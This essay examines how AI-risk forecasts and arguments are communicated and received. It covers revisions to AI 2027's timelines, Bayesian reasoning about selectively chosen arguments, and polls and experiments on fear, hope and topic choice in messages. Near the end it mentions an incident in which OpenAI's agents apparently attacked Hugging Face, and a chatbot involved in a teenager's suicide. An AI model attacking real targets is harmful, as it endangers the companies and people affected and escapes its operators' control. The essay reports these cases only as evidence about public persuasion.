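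Early in 2026 several newspapers reported that the forecasters had changed their minds. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The forecasters replied in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the articles contained substantial errors. Several had compared the old mode with a new median, which exaggerates the delay. If the forecaster in the table moved her median from 2029 to 2030, a journalist who compared 2030 with her old mode of 2027 would report a delay of three years instead of one. Some articles also attributed to Kokotajlo a forecast that came from Lifland's settings on the project's website.

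The forecasters admitted that they hadn't reported their old medians or new mode very prominently, and they changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings first. Journalists should have checked which statistic they were quoting, but the mistake is easy to make when the title contains a single year.

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project published an update in which Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder, an AI able to do all of an AI company's coding, earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Within three months, anyone who had learned from the January headlines that the danger was receding had outdated information. Mid-2028 is still more than a year after the superhuman coder appears in the story.

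### Grading the predictions

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), and concluded that the progress they could measure had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Their two other estimates in 2026 were higher, at about 75% and 70% to 90%.

These percentages are easier to understand as dates. The superhuman coder was forecast to arrive 23 months after publication. At 65% of the forecast pace, the same progress takes about 35 months, which moves the date to March 2028. At 70% to 90%, the date falls between May 2027 and January 2028. These dates assume that the pace stays constant. The 65% figure therefore means a delay of about a year, not that the forecast was two-thirds right.

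The AI Futures Project said it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025 because METR hadn't yet published a study in which AI tools slowed them down. The project's estimate of the speed-up in late 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for early 2025. A reader had pointed out that the data were poor, with users of one 2026 model reporting speed-ups from 30% to 700%.

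The forecasters deserve credit for grading themselves in public, but they chose the grading method. A commenter in *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?* argued that admirers were giving them too much credit for predictions only four months ahead, and that even those predicted events looked likely to take 40% to 50% longer than forecast. He also found the story annoying to evaluate because it was deliberately faster than the forecasters' median. If events lag behind the story, the forecasters can say they expected this, so a fair grade also has to compare events with their medians.

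Good grades for 2025 do not show that the later, more alarming parts are right either. In a forecasting survey, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster gains on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. But two people can predict the same scores and disagree about what they mean. Epoch describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the founders of Mechanize, who think benchmarks are a weaker guide to progress towards human-level AI than Lifland does.

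### The case for and against naming a date

Critics of dated scenarios object mainly to false precision. When a story assigns a month to each event, its guesses look like the output of a calculation. A critic who writes as titotal examined the statistical model behind *AI 2027* and found several faults. The forecasters agreed that a graph they had posted on Twitter didn't represent the model's typical path to superhuman coders in March 2027, and apologised. They also dropped one of their arguments that progress would accelerate. They accepted that another part of the model required them to guess the highest score AI could reach on a test, but thought a guess was better than fitting no curve.

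The forecasters' defence of dates is that people can check them. They wrote that they had put a lot of effort into "concrete, falsifiable predictions", and the grading and titotal's criticism were possible only because they gave numbers. If they had said that AI might transform the world "within a few years", nobody could have told them in February 2026 that events were behind schedule.

To be testable, a forecast needs a probability as well as a date. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expects events to have clearly falsified Anthropic's prediction by the middle of 2027, but notes that it's unclear how likely Anthropic thought the prediction was. Some of the company's statements, such as "we expect", sound like more than 50%, but others don't. A miss should damage Anthropic's credibility a lot if it meant 90%, but very little if it meant 30%. Judging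 the outcome could also take a while if companies don't release their most powerful systems quickly.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes predictions for the coming year and later grades them. Of the 69 it made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. Most commentators don't let readers check their record this way. But forecasters also have to publish their probabilities, because a 48% hit rate would be excellent for predictions made at even odds and terrible for predictions made at 90%.

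The critics are right about the title and the level of detail, but their objection doesn't justify avoiding dates. The forecasters could have kept every testable prediction and still told readers, wherever the title appeared, that they expected events to move more slowly.

### What to publish with a forecast

A forecaster who expects to revise a date can publish four things with it: the spread of her probabilities, the conditions she assumes, the signs that would change her mind, and a log of past changes. An invented example could be this short:

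- I give a 10% chance that AI can do all of a leading AI company's coding by the end of 2027, a 50% chance by the end of 2029, and an 80% chance by the end of 2036.
- This assumes that no law or agreement deliberately slows development.
- I'd move the median earlier if a company let AI make most changes to its code without human review. I'd move it later if coding tools stopped improving for a year.
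- In March 2026 my median was 2031. I moved it because AI systems were completing longer projects than I had expected.

The probabilities leave a one in five chance that it happens after 2036 or never, so a reader can't fairly call the forecast wrong in 2030. Giving best and worst cases may also increase trust. Stanford News (2019) reports that adding them to a prediction of sea-level rise raised the share of people with high trust in the scientists by 7.9 percentage points. But a forecaster shouldn't widen her range just to avoid being wrong, because people can't plan around a range from next year to the end of the century. Exaggerated uncertainty can also mislead people. The University of Copenhagen (2026) describes an experiment prompted by US health authorities, who began to stress uncertainty about vaccines and autism although the research is fairly clear. In the experiment, even subtle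 changes in wording could affect how people saw the vaccines and the authorities.

The conditions attached to a forecast have mattered more since company heads began calling for a slowdown in September 2026. The AI Futures Project assumes in its forecasts that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If companies slow down and mid-2028 passes without an automated coder, that won't show that Kokotajlo was wrong, though many people will probably think it does. It helps to state the condition beforehand, because a forecaster who brings it up only after the date has passed will seem to be making excuses.

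The log should keep the old numbers beside the new ones and compare the same statistic, such as the median, for the same definition of the event. Keeping such a log may reduce people's trust in the forecaster. Stedtnitz and colleagues cite an experiment by Joshua Freitag and colleagues, who found that when news organisations retract a claim, people's beliefs become more accurate but their trust falls. A forecaster who wants her audience to be well informed should accept that loss and put the correction where people will find the original, such as directly under an old video.

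## What arguments and counterarguments do to estimates of risk

People at a talk on AI risk hear the arguments the speaker chose. Even if those arguments are all sound, how much they should change a listener's mind depends on what the speaker could have said if the risk weren't real.

Suppose a listener puts the risk at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. When she hears an argument, she should multiply those odds by the likelihood that such an argument would be available if the risk is real, divided by the likelihood if it isn't. If that ratio is 3, the odds become 3 to 4 and her estimate rises to 43% (3 ÷ 7). If the speaker could have found an argument almost as good whether or not the risk is real, the ratio might be only 1.2. The odds then become 1.2 to 4, and her estimate rises to 23%.

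How much a convincing argument should change a listener's estimate of risk depends on how the speaker found it. Suppose any one argument has a 30% chance of looking convincing if the risk is real and a 10% chance if it isn't. If a speaker picks one argument at random, it is three times as likely to look convincing if the risk is real. A campaigner who searches 17 independent arguments will find at least one that looks convincing 99.8% of the time if the risk is real and 83% of the time if it isn't, so this result is only 1.2 times as likely if the risk is real.

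Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, gives an example with a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, both equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The chance that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, because it depends on the speaker's rule for choosing what to report. Three possible rules give very different answers:

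| The speaker's rule | Chance that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Pick three flips in advance and report how they landed | 89% |
| Report every head | 6% |
| Report three heads whenever there are at least three | 59% |

Under the second rule, the listener can work out that the other seven flips were tails. A campaigner comes closest to following the third rule. Her listeners learn a little from what she reports, but much less than they would under the first rule.

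Yudkowsky takes a stricter view in an earlier post, *The Bottom Line*. He imagines two box owners bidding to hire a clever arguer, who will try to persuade buyers that the winner's box contains a diamond. He holds that the arguer's conclusion is evidence only of which owner paid more. In *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, dkl9 (2023) replies that many false claims are hard to argue for convincingly, so an arguer who manages it has provided some evidence. This seems right, provided that listeners aren't too easily convinced.

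Yudkowsky also warns against using a speaker's selection of evidence as an excuse to ignore unwelcome arguments. Someone who has followed the AI debate for years probably knows the best arguments for his own side. When an opposing campaigner leaves them out, he has no reason to suppose there are others he hasn't heard, so he still has to deal with the facts she cites. A newcomer who has heard only one side has much better reason to be wary.

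### When a weak argument backfires

An argument for a claim can be a reason to believe it less. Econlib's *The Bayesian Prisoners Dilemma* advises readers to ask whether the evidence is stronger or weaker than they would have expected. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is real. She expects the speaker's best case but hears a weak one. If an argument that weak is half as likely when the risk is real as when it isn't, her estimate should fall to 11%.

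*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) tested this with a game. Two contestants can see five sticks, which are between one and nine inches long, and each contestant shows one stick to a judge who can't see the rest. The first contestant wins if the judge decides that the sticks average more than five inches, and the second wins if the judge decides they average less. If the first contestant shows a six-inch stick, it is weak evidence for a high average, but the judge may wonder why he didn't show a longer one.

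The 723 participants first said which stick they expected each contestant to show, and then played the judge. About two thirds expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. When these people saw a weak stick, their belief in that contestant's side averaged 34.7 on a 100-point scale on which 50 was neutral, so the weak evidence lowered their belief in the side it supported. The other third didn't expect the strongest stick, and their belief averaged 50.1 after they saw a weak one.

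Many people don't allow for selection. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke found that a substantial fraction of participants in his experiments considered only the information in front of them and treated it as typical of what they hadn't seen. An audience at a talk on AI risk probably includes some people who allow for selection and some who don't, so the same weak argument could raise some listeners' estimates and lower others'.

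### The AI Impacts polls

In 2024, AI Impacts tested real arguments about AI in four quick polls of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* calls the project "small and scrappy" and says it involved no careful analysis or error checking. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated from 1 to 5 how compelling it was, and estimated the likelihood again.

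In the first round, AI Impacts showed counterarguments below each argument. Afterwards, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them, although many of those who lowered their estimates said they found the argument fairly compelling. In the main round, AI Impacts left out the counterarguments, and 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%.

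The fall in the first round is less likely to be due to chance than the rise in the main round. If people who changed their estimates were equally likely to raise or lower them, a split at least as uneven as the first round's 21 to 7 would occur about 1% of the time, and one at least as uneven as the main round's, roughly 100 to 75, would occur about 7% of the time. But the first round was very small, and AI Impacts didn't randomly assign who saw counterarguments, so some other difference between the rounds might explain why their results differed.

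The dramatic reversal after counterarguments were added needn't be embarrassing for humans, as one commenter felt it was. Someone who has heard for years that AI might destroy humanity, but never why it might not, learns more from the objection than from the argument. We can't tell from the polls whether this happened, or whether people's estimates were more accurate before or after.

One of the eleven arguments was a placebo. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but the argument was only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it third most compelling, though it was third worst at raising estimates of risk. AI Impacts took this as evidence against the idea that the public can recognise a good argument, but participants may have thought it was a good argument about music. In either case, campaigners shouldn't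 choose messages by asking people how compelling they are. One participant, for example, rated an argument 4 out of 5 but cut his estimate from 26% to 0%.

The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates, though campaigners often use it. Participants read that experts gave extinction a substantial chance, "e.g. 5%". The median starting estimate was 11% and the mean was 24%, so most participants learned that experts were less worried than they were. A commenter suggested that people had adjusted towards the experts' number, which would be reasonable. Campaigners who quote a median of 5% to an already frightened audience may well calm it.

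Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control raised estimates most, followed by arguments about AI systems as a rival species or as capable agents with goals of their own. With eleven arguments and 500 people, only about 45 would have read each one, so the exact order is not reliable.

How people entered their answers also affected their estimates. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range. People with buttons gave substantially lower estimates before they had read anything, perhaps because options such as "less than 1%" made a low answer seem more acceptable. People with sliders changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to set a slider to the same position twice. Some apparent changes of mind were therefore just imprecise slider placement, which is a problem when the effect under study is only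 about 1.3%.

### The Harvard event

In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience for another 13. Kestin had collected objections beforehand and asked, for example, whether language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human data. Kestin and Soares report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

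About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed a survey both before and after. They estimated the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this was a move of only one band, because respondents had to choose from seven bands. Most respondents (54) gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

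The people who had heard least about the subject moved most:

| Previous exposure to the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Sensible listeners would produce some of this pattern, since an argument should have little effect on someone who already knows it. The 20% of experts who lowered their estimates were only two people. But estimates were unrelated to previous exposure before the event, and afterwards the people with less exposure gave higher estimates than those who knew the arguments best.

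The study had no control group, so it can't show that the event caused these changes. Participants reported their previous exposure only after the event, when the talk could already have affected how they described themselves. Soares gave the talk and co-authored the study.

The audience was also unusual. Before the talk, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk, compared with 70% of American voters polled in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. People who choose to attend a lecture on human extinction may be easier to convince than those who don't.

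If the talk did raise people's estimates, Soares's case may have been better than the audience expected. A listener who can predict that a talk will raise her estimate should raise it beforehand, so an audience that allows properly for the speaker's choice of arguments should, on average, move only if his case is better or worse than expected. It would take a series of talks to rule out the possibility that Soares's case was just better than expected. If speakers who warn of the risk and speakers who dismiss it both reliably move audiences their own way, audiences aren't allowing enough for the speaker's choice of arguments.

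### Whether more confidence means more learning

The Harvard attendees' average confidence in their estimates also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. People who had heard only a little about the subject gained the most, 0.80 points. People whose estimates went up also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares consider a sign that they had updated their beliefs and gained clarity. They may be right, since good evidence ought to make people more confident, but hearing only one side can also have that effect.

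For *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) asked 1,261 Americans to read about a school whose water supply was drying up and recommend whether it should merge with another. The control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Everyone else read the neutral point and only one side's three arguments.

People who read only one side felt as well informed and as competent to decide as the control group. They were also more confident in their recommendations, averaging 71 out of 100, compared with 65 in the control group. Reading only the case for merging raised the share who recommended it by 33 percentage points relative to the control group, and reading only the case against lowered it by 32.

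Some of them then read the other side's arguments. Their confidence fell from 71 to 67, and overall they recommended merging about as often as the control group did. Gehlbach and colleagues had expected them to hold on to their first opinion more strongly. The result is encouraging for anyone who worries that a one-sided talk does permanent damage, but the school was imaginary, so the participants had no loyalty to it.

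Unlike people who had read only one side, the Harvard audience heard objections, but a moderator raised them and Soares answered them. Someone could repeat the event, have a well-informed critic speak for the next hour, and then measure confidence again. If the newcomers had learned something solid, much of their new confidence should remain. It would also help to test their discernment and ask them for the best objection to Soares's case.

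### A controlled experiment with AI experts

One study of AI-risk arguments, Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, did have a control group. Field surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, mostly academics, and randomly gave each of them one of four short readings. Three were warnings: an excerpt in which Stuart Russell summarises fears about AI alignment, Bill Joy's essay on the dangers of several new technologies, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future. The control was a WIRED article about preventing malicious use of AI that didn't mention extinction. Participants rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after reading.

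Concern rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant, and people reacted similarly whichever text they had read. They found Russell's excerpt the most convincing of the warnings. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per group, so the study could reliably detect only differences of around 0.8 standard deviations. The study is good evidence that a few minutes' reading doesn't transform experts' opinions, but it can't rule out an effect as large as the one at Harvard.

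Some participants had objections to the readings that more warnings of the same kind wouldn't have answered. One complained of naive extrapolation "from a graph" and compared it to assuming that computer chips will keep shrinking forever.

Field suggests that much of the scepticism among AI experts comes from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement with it. Among participants who knew the term "scalable oversight", which means keeping control of AI systems more capable than people, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so their worry may explain their knowledge. The experiment tested directly, though very weakly, whether reading changes minds, and found no clear sign that it does.

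### Stating an objection and answering it

A two-sided message states the main counterarguments as well as the case for its conclusion. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) describes a meta-analysis by Daniel O'Keefe which found that the persuasiveness of these messages depends on whether they rebut the counterarguments. Two-sided messages with rebuttals were more persuasive than one-sided messages by about 0.16 standard deviations in 42 studies, while those without rebuttals were less persuasive than one-sided messages by about 0.10 in 65 studies. Allen, Hale and colleagues (1990), in *Testing a model of message sidedness*, found the same ranking in an experiment with 17 messages.

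This fits the AI Impacts polls, where estimates fell when counterarguments appeared without replies. A commenter there proposed adding a reply to each counterargument, hoping this would cancel the effect of merely seeing an objection and give readers a fuller understanding of the argument.

These averages are a poor guide to any particular talk. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, pooled the same 107 studies and found that two-sided messages were on average no more or less persuasive than one-sided ones. They also calculated that the result of a new study would probably fall somewhere between more than half a standard deviation in favour of one-sided messages and about the same in favour of two-sided ones. When they calculated such ranges for specific audiences or types of message, across several kinds of message choice, 90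 of the 93 ranges still included effects in both directions.

The studies give a fair-minded speaker no general reason to expect to lose support by raising objections and answering them. Other honest habits slightly increased persuasion on average. Messages were more persuasive when they stated their conclusion openly (by 0.20 standard deviations), set out their supporting arguments in full (0.28) and named their sources (0.14), although the sources in the studies of that last habit were mostly good. Strong arguments also beat weak ones by more when people thought carefully about the message, so an attentive audience helps a speaker with a good case, while one with a bad case has a motive to distract people.

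Two-sided messages may matter most for people who already disagree. In three studies with 963 participants, Xu and Petty (2022) found in *Two-Sided Messages Promote Openness for a Variety of Deeply Entrenched Attitudes* that such messages could make people with strong attitudes more open to the other side. A speaker who wants to inform sceptics could reasonably count that openness as success, even if the sceptics don't adopt the speaker's view.

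None of this shows that rebuttals make beliefs more accurate. A speaker can choose to answer only the weak objections, and her audience may then think it has heard both sides when it hasn't heard the strongest objections. Yudkowsky thinks that two opposed advocates are almost as good as one curious investigator when there are only two possible answers, because each has a motive to bring up what the other leaves out. He adds that real problems often have many sides. In a debate between someone who expects extinction and someone who expects no danger, neither has much reason to explain why the risk might be 5%.

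A speaker giving a talk alone can ask a critic to choose the objection and approve its wording. She might then say:

"Some researchers think language models will be safer than earlier kinds of AI, because they learn from human writing and understand what we want. I agree that they understand it. But a con man also understands what his victims want, so I don't think understanding is enough."

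## What fear, hope and choice of topic change

Two speakers can make the same argument about AI risk and answer the same objections, but one may dwell on how people could die and the other on what people can do to prevent it. A campaigner can also talk about jobs or children instead of extinction. Researchers have tested several of these choices, but some asked how dangerous people thought AI was, while others asked which policies people supported or which message they found most compelling. A message can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

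### A fearful article and a hopeful one

For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different article explaining that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe if people misused them or lost control of them. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope. The control group read none of the articles.

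| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| How high is the existential risk from AI? | The fearful article raised ratings most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one |
| Should a federal agency regulate AI? | All three articles raised support, with no significant difference between them |
| Should there be a six-month pause on some AI development? | The fearful article had the strongest effect |
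| Do you intend to read or talk about AI risks in the next six months? | The fearful and hopeful articles both raised intentions, but only slightly |

Participants rated the existential risk on a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The fearful article raised the share who answered 7 from 2% to 9% and cut the share who answered 1 to a third of the control group's. It would probably have raised ratings further if readers hadn't found it less credible than the other articles.

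People use labels such as "extremely high" differently, but Johanna also asked how likely a catastrophe was within five and ten years, and found the same difference between the groups. The fearful article therefore seems to have raised people's estimates as well as their alarm, though she could not check whether the higher estimates were more accurate.

The hopeful article produced the highest average support for regulation, but its lead was small enough to be due to chance. An automatic summary posted under Johanna's results nevertheless stated that a hopeful appeal "creates greater support for AI regulation". A safer conclusion is that the hopeful article did at least as well as the fearful one.

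Yet participants who felt more fear were also more likely to support regulation. Johanna's explanation is that the hopeful article made up for causing less fear by being more credible and by making regulation seem more likely to work. A frightened person who thinks nothing can be done has little reason to want a new regulator. But Johanna randomly assigned only the articles, so the link between fear and support doesn't prove that fear caused the support. People who already wanted regulation may have found any of the articles more frightening.

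The study used only one article for each tone, so the results can't separate the effect of tone from the effects of other differences between the articles. The hopeful article also described efforts to reduce the risk, which the fearful one left out, and readers may have responded to that information more than to the tone. Johanna wrote the articles herself to keep them comparable, but she agreed that they still differed in other ways. She also advises caution because she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. A stronger experiment would use several articles for each tone and give the same facts in all of them.

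### Asking people whether they changed their minds

Another test produced much more dramatic results, but its evidence was much weaker. Wilson, who wants outreach to build a mass movement, had 100 Americans each spend about three minutes reading one of four texts about AI risk. Afterwards, 79% said they had become more concerned, and about 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. Wilson wrote that the results "confirm" that public opinion on AI risk is easy to influence.

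He didn't measure anyone's opinion before the reading and had no control group, so he relied on participants' own reports of how the text had affected them. Twenty of the 100 participants were his friends and family. Far fewer people raised their estimates in the AI Impacts polls, which collected estimates both before and after an argument.

Wilson also misread an effect size of 0.228 as showing that the texts had a moderate impact on concern. That figure measures how much the results for the four texts differed from one another, and the differences weren't statistically significant. So the pilot doesn't show which text worked best, and it is weak evidence that any of them worked.

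Even an accurate measurement of the rise in concern wouldn't have revealed mistakes in the texts. One text included the claim that large language models "have a goal to maximize a utility function". Developers adjust models during training to score well on some measure, but that doesn't mean a trained model has that score as its goal. The claim could make readers more worried and leave them with a worse understanding of the systems.

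### Gloom and sympathy

Alarming material can also make people more negative about AI in general without clearly changing their beliefs about a particular danger. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles. One excerpt warned that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. After reading the packet, people were much more negative about AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. The results were inconclusive on whether their views changed about the risk of people losing control of AI.

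The change in people's general view is the most reliable of these results, because Hou and colleagues asked the same question about society before and after the reading. They asked different questions before and after about safety testing and loss of control, to avoid repetition, and every participant got them in the same order. The change of questions could therefore explain some of the apparent loss of faith in testing.

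The main part of the experiment tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views. Another 718 people read fairly neutral explanations of language models or recommendation systems. Some versions described how the models "think", while others described the same content in terms of mechanisms. The wording made little or no difference to people's views. If the same is true of warnings, campaigners would lose little by no longer writing that an AI "wants" or "schemes" when the evidence doesn't support it. But Hou and colleagues tested a single reading, and years of such language might have a larger effect.

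Stirring people's emotions doesn't necessarily lead them to act, either. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which people read letters about climate change from imaginary people in 2050. In one version, the writer was the reader's future child. The letters increased empathy with people in 2050 but had no detectable effect on support for climate policy or on related donations.

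### Which topics people find compelling

Some campaigners conclude that they should talk about something other than extinction. The most direct evidence for this view comes from the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI. In October 2025, its study *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

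They used best-worst ranking. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. In the simplest way of scoring, a message that appeared 1,000 times and that people picked as best 400 times and as worst 150 times would score +25%. Because people have to choose, they can't give every message high marks, as they often do on rating scales.

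The jobs theme came first. The children theme also did very well, with the least variation between messages. Existential risk came last overall. It was worst or second worst for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the abstract slightly overstates the result when it calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

The ranking shows which messages people prefer, but not how well any of them works. Each person has to pick both a best and a worst message, so some theme must come first and another last, whether all six are persuasive or none is. Suppose a message about jobs would get 30 people in 100 to sign a petition and a message about extinction would get 25. If nearly everyone slightly prefers the jobs message, the extinction message could come last by a wide margin and still be worth using.

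Trippenbach and colleagues didn't measure whether the messages changed people's beliefs or led them to act. An appealing message doesn't always change beliefs. In the AI Impacts polls, the placebo argument about music scored well on appeal but badly on changing estimates. Seismic's own focus groups also give reason to doubt that the winning theme would produce the most action. People cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the subject with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

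Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. The average for mental health fell sharply because of one message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Better wording might have raised the average for existential risk too, though Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme mattered more than a message's style.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons why warnings of extinction fail to mobilise people. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and pay less attention to dangers unconnected to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies explain reactions to AI. Johanna's results show that warnings of catastrophe can increase support for regulation, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that most people ignore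 them. But she compared her articles with no article, while Seismic compared extinction with jobs, so talking about extinction could be better than saying nothing and still worse than talking about jobs.

### The effect of a real incident

The ranking may also be out of date, because the attacks by AI agents in 2026 gave campaigners a real example. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August, in which people used a dial to register their reactions to a script. In the first script, the reason given to worry about catastrophe was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

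The second script replaced the executives with the story of how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants hadn't heard about the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that catastrophic risks no longer seemed implausible.

This is suggestive, but Engagious doesn't say how many people took part, and it changed other parts of the script at the same time, such as by acknowledging that AI risk sounds like science fiction. The story also supports some fears better than others. It shows that agents can attack real targets, which is a good reason to take loss of control more seriously. But it reminded several participants of *Terminator*, and nothing in the incident suggests that AI systems hate people.

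Fear of catastrophe may not be necessary to win support for regulation. In the first round, participants supported all six policies that Engagious described, including government testing and compulsory incident reporting, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Campaigners who only want those policies may therefore have little reason to frighten people, though anyone who wants the public to understand the danger still has to explain it.

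### Vivid cases and how common they are

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend telling stories of actual harm. Their main example is Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose suicide led to a lawsuit over his conversations with a chatbot. When newspapers covered his death in August 2025, searches for "AI regulation" rose from almost nothing. They write that vivid stories of present harms can raise the importance of AI as a political issue "regardless of how common they may be".

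This advice relies on the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Trippenbach and colleagues say openly that it leads people to believe such deaths are more common than they may be. Each story is true, but campaigners who follow the advice can expect their audience to draw a false conclusion from it.

Their reason is political. The public ranks AI well below problems such as war and unemployment, and politicians are unlikely to confront powerful companies over an issue that few voters care about. Anger about present harms could lead to compulsory safety tests, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, which would also help against catastrophic risks. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this to how separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy security grew into a lasting environmental agenda. They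 concede that the same anger might produce only shallow measures, such as age limits for chatbots.

This is a good reason to talk about present harms, but it doesn't justify leaving out how common they are. A rare harm can still justify a law if it is severe and easy to prevent. An honest campaigner can therefore tell the story and argue from the harm's severity, as long as she also says how often such cases happen or that nobody knows.

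The omission can also lead people to support the wrong remedy. Suppose a campaigner tells the story of a pensioner who lost her savings to a caller using an AI copy of her grandson's voice. Listeners might think this happens to one pensioner in 50 each year when the true figure is one in 50,000. They could then demand that the police concentrate on voice cloning rather than on an ordinary telephone fraud that robs a hundred times as many people.

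A campaign about children can mislead in another way if the people running it mainly want to prevent extinction. Someone who signs a petition for safer chatbots may not want to help stop the development of advanced AI. If the organisers intend to use her support for that, hiding their intention withholds information that matters to her decision. Many campaigners sincerely worry about both, and they can solve the problem by saying so.

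### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other concerns

Many critics worry instead that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial in *Nature* that dismissed existential-risk narratives as "fearmongering" and called for serious discussion of "actual risks".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They had ChatGPT rewrite the headlines and opening lines of real news stories in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the writing would be similar. Participants saw five items about existential risks, five about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, five about benefits, or, in the control group, none.

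The researchers then asked whether AI could cause various harms. In the second and third experiments they also asked how likely the harms were within ten years and how significant they would be. Headlines about existential risk raised belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third.

Concern about immediate harms didn't consistently fall. In the first experiment, the existential headlines raised belief that AI could cause immediate harms, by 0.18 points. The best evidence for distraction comes from the second experiment, where people who saw those headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the large number of tests. In the larger third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher,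 which could easily have been chance. People in every group of that experiment thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

These results are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make individuals stop caring about bias or lost jobs. But participants could rate every danger as highly as they liked, while parliaments and charities have limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

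*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers public debate and policy as well, and judges the claim of distraction "largely unsupported". It finds that attention to immediate harms has not decreased and has sometimes grown alongside talk of extinction. That counts against a simple version of the claim, but attention to those harms might have grown even faster without such talk.

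Seismic's strategy depends partly on whether a campaign about immediate harms distracts people from the risk of extinction, which Hoes and Gilardi don't discuss. If people who join a campaign about jobs never hear why its organisers fear a catastrophe, they may consider the problem solved once the government pays for retraining.

### Whether campaigners may mislead for a good cause

Some advocates doubt that a scrupulous campaign can win. A commenter on Johanna's results argued that fear drives most voters and that AI risk is too abstract to frighten them. He said he knows a superintelligence is more dangerous than a snake, but only the snake would make him act at once. He wanted research on how to provoke "a more emotional, tangible fear of AI risk". Wilson rejects fearmongering, but he too thinks governments act on great dangers only when the public forces them to.

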